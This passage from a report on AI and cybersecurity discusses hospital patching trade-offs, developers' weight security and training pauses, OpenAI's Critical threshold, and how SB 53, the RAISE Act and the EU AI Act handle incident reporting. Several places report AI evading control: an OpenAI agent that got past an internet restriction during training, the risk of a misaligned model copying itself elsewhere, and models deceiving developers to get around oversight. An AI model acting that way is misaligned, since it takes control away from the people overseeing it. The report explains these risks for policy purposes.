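Even so, a hospital should usually install important fixes quickly. Suppose installing a fix immediately carries a 0.5% chance of a one-day outage, and two weeks of testing would cut this to 0.1%. Testing would then prevent 0.004 days of outage on average. But suppose criminals also have a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of using the flaw to disrupt the hospital for three weeks. Waiting two weeks would then add about 0.03 days of disruption on average, roughly seven times what testing would prevent. If the other invented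 numbers stay the same, waiting makes sense only when the daily chance of attack is below about 1 in 70,000.

That calculation covers only one hospital. If every hospital in a city installs the same faulty update overnight, none of them can take the others' patients. Suppliers can reduce this danger by updating a few hospitals in each region first, though the rest stay exposed to attack for longer. After its outages, Cloudflare decided to introduce all such changes gradually.

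### What AI developers can do

Securing model weights makes it harder for thieves to steal a model and for a misaligned model to copy itself elsewhere. This security slows research, because fewer employees can work with the weights and each has to pass more checks. Better isolation of test environments would have prevented most of the known 2026 break-ins, but tests without internet access are less realistic, which is why AISI gave its agents access.

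Developers can also restrict who uses a model's hacking abilities. In May 2026 Anthropic said that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models, with fewer restrictions on hacking than ordinary users face.

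The restrictions mainly give defenders time. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations warned of a "limited window" to strengthen defences. If open-weight models caught up with the April version of Mythos Preview by November, as AISI's estimate implies, defenders' head start ended before most of the repairs were finished, although Anthropic prioritises the most serious flaws.

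OpenAI ties its strictest precautions to a level of ability that it calls Critical. Under the April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can do either of these things:

- find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems, without human help;
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when someone gives it only a broad goal.

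At this level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release, because a model this capable could do harm from inside the company. It also calls for halting development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

In August 2026, OpenAI paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, and on 1 September it placed the model at the Critical level. It gave only a small group of testers access to the full hacking abilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Irregular saw no successful attacks by Astra on fully hardened targets, so OpenAI seems to have acted before outside tests clearly showed that the model met the definition of Critical. Acting early was sensible, because the first proof could have been a successful attack.

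OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their work after the summer's break-ins. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

A pause gives staff time to repair their controls, but the repairs may not work. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got past a restriction on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that training run, announced a broader pause and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Each pause delays a company while its rivals carry on, so companies acting alone will probably keep their pauses short.

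### What the law requires

Neither the two American state laws nor the EU's AI Act limits how good a model may be at hacking. The state laws apply only to developers of the most powerful models. The EU's Act also covers many other AI systems, but its duties on "systemic risks", shown in the table, apply only to the most powerful models. For these models, the three laws differ mainly in how quickly a developer must report an incident and how much it can be fined.

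| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Cyber risk and loss of control | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk | Much the same | Test models, reduce "systemic risks" and protect models from attackers |
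| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's SB 53 makes some voluntary promises binding, because the state can fine a large developer that breaks its own published plan. The plan must cover the security of unreleased model weights and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. But the developer writes the plan and can weaken it later if it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

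California's incident-reporting law also has a large gap. Developers must report a theft of weights or a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. No published account of the attack on Hugging Face mentions injuries, so whether a developer would have to report a similar attack would probably depend on how officials interpret the rule on deception.

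The EU's fines could be much larger. A company with $20 billion in annual sales could be fined up to $600 million. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply with the law, and lists both cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks they should assess. Companies that sign the code agree to report a serious theft of model weights within five days, even if nobody is hurt. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law, but can show in other ways that they comply.

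Congress has not passed a comparable national law. *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel on 1 December where experts urged AI developers and infrastructure companies to cooperate more closely. None of the three laws requires a developer to give hospitals or utilities early access to its models, so programmes such as Project Glasswing remain voluntary.

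### Measures that work against each other

Open-weight models could help defenders who have little money. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending code or patients' data to anyone or applying to a developer for access. By contrast, most of the partners Anthropic named for Project Glasswing are very large companies.

But attackers get the same model. An attacker may need only one flaw that works, while a hospital has to fix every serious one, even in equipment it can't update itself. Publishing the weights of a much better hacking model would therefore probably harm poor defenders more than it helped them, at least at first. The Center for AI Safety recommends delaying the release of advances in finding flaws until defenders have used them on common software and installed the fixes widely. Hospitals that wanted to run such a model themselves would also have to wait.

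Defensive AI creates another conflict, because the access that lets it stop an intruder also lets it lock out the staff. Suppose ransomware encrypts ten of a hospital's computers a minute. If a technician takes 30 minutes to approve a response, the hospital would lose 300 computers. But if an AI system could disconnect anything without approval and judged 1,000 suspicious events a day, an error rate of 0.1% would mean one mistake a day, some of which could cut off equipment that patients need.

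A hospital could let its defensive AI system disconnect office computers on its own but require a person's approval before it acted on medical equipment or administrators' accounts. Waiting for approval would give intruders who reached that equipment or those accounts more time to do damage, but the limits would also protect patients if an attacker took over the AI.
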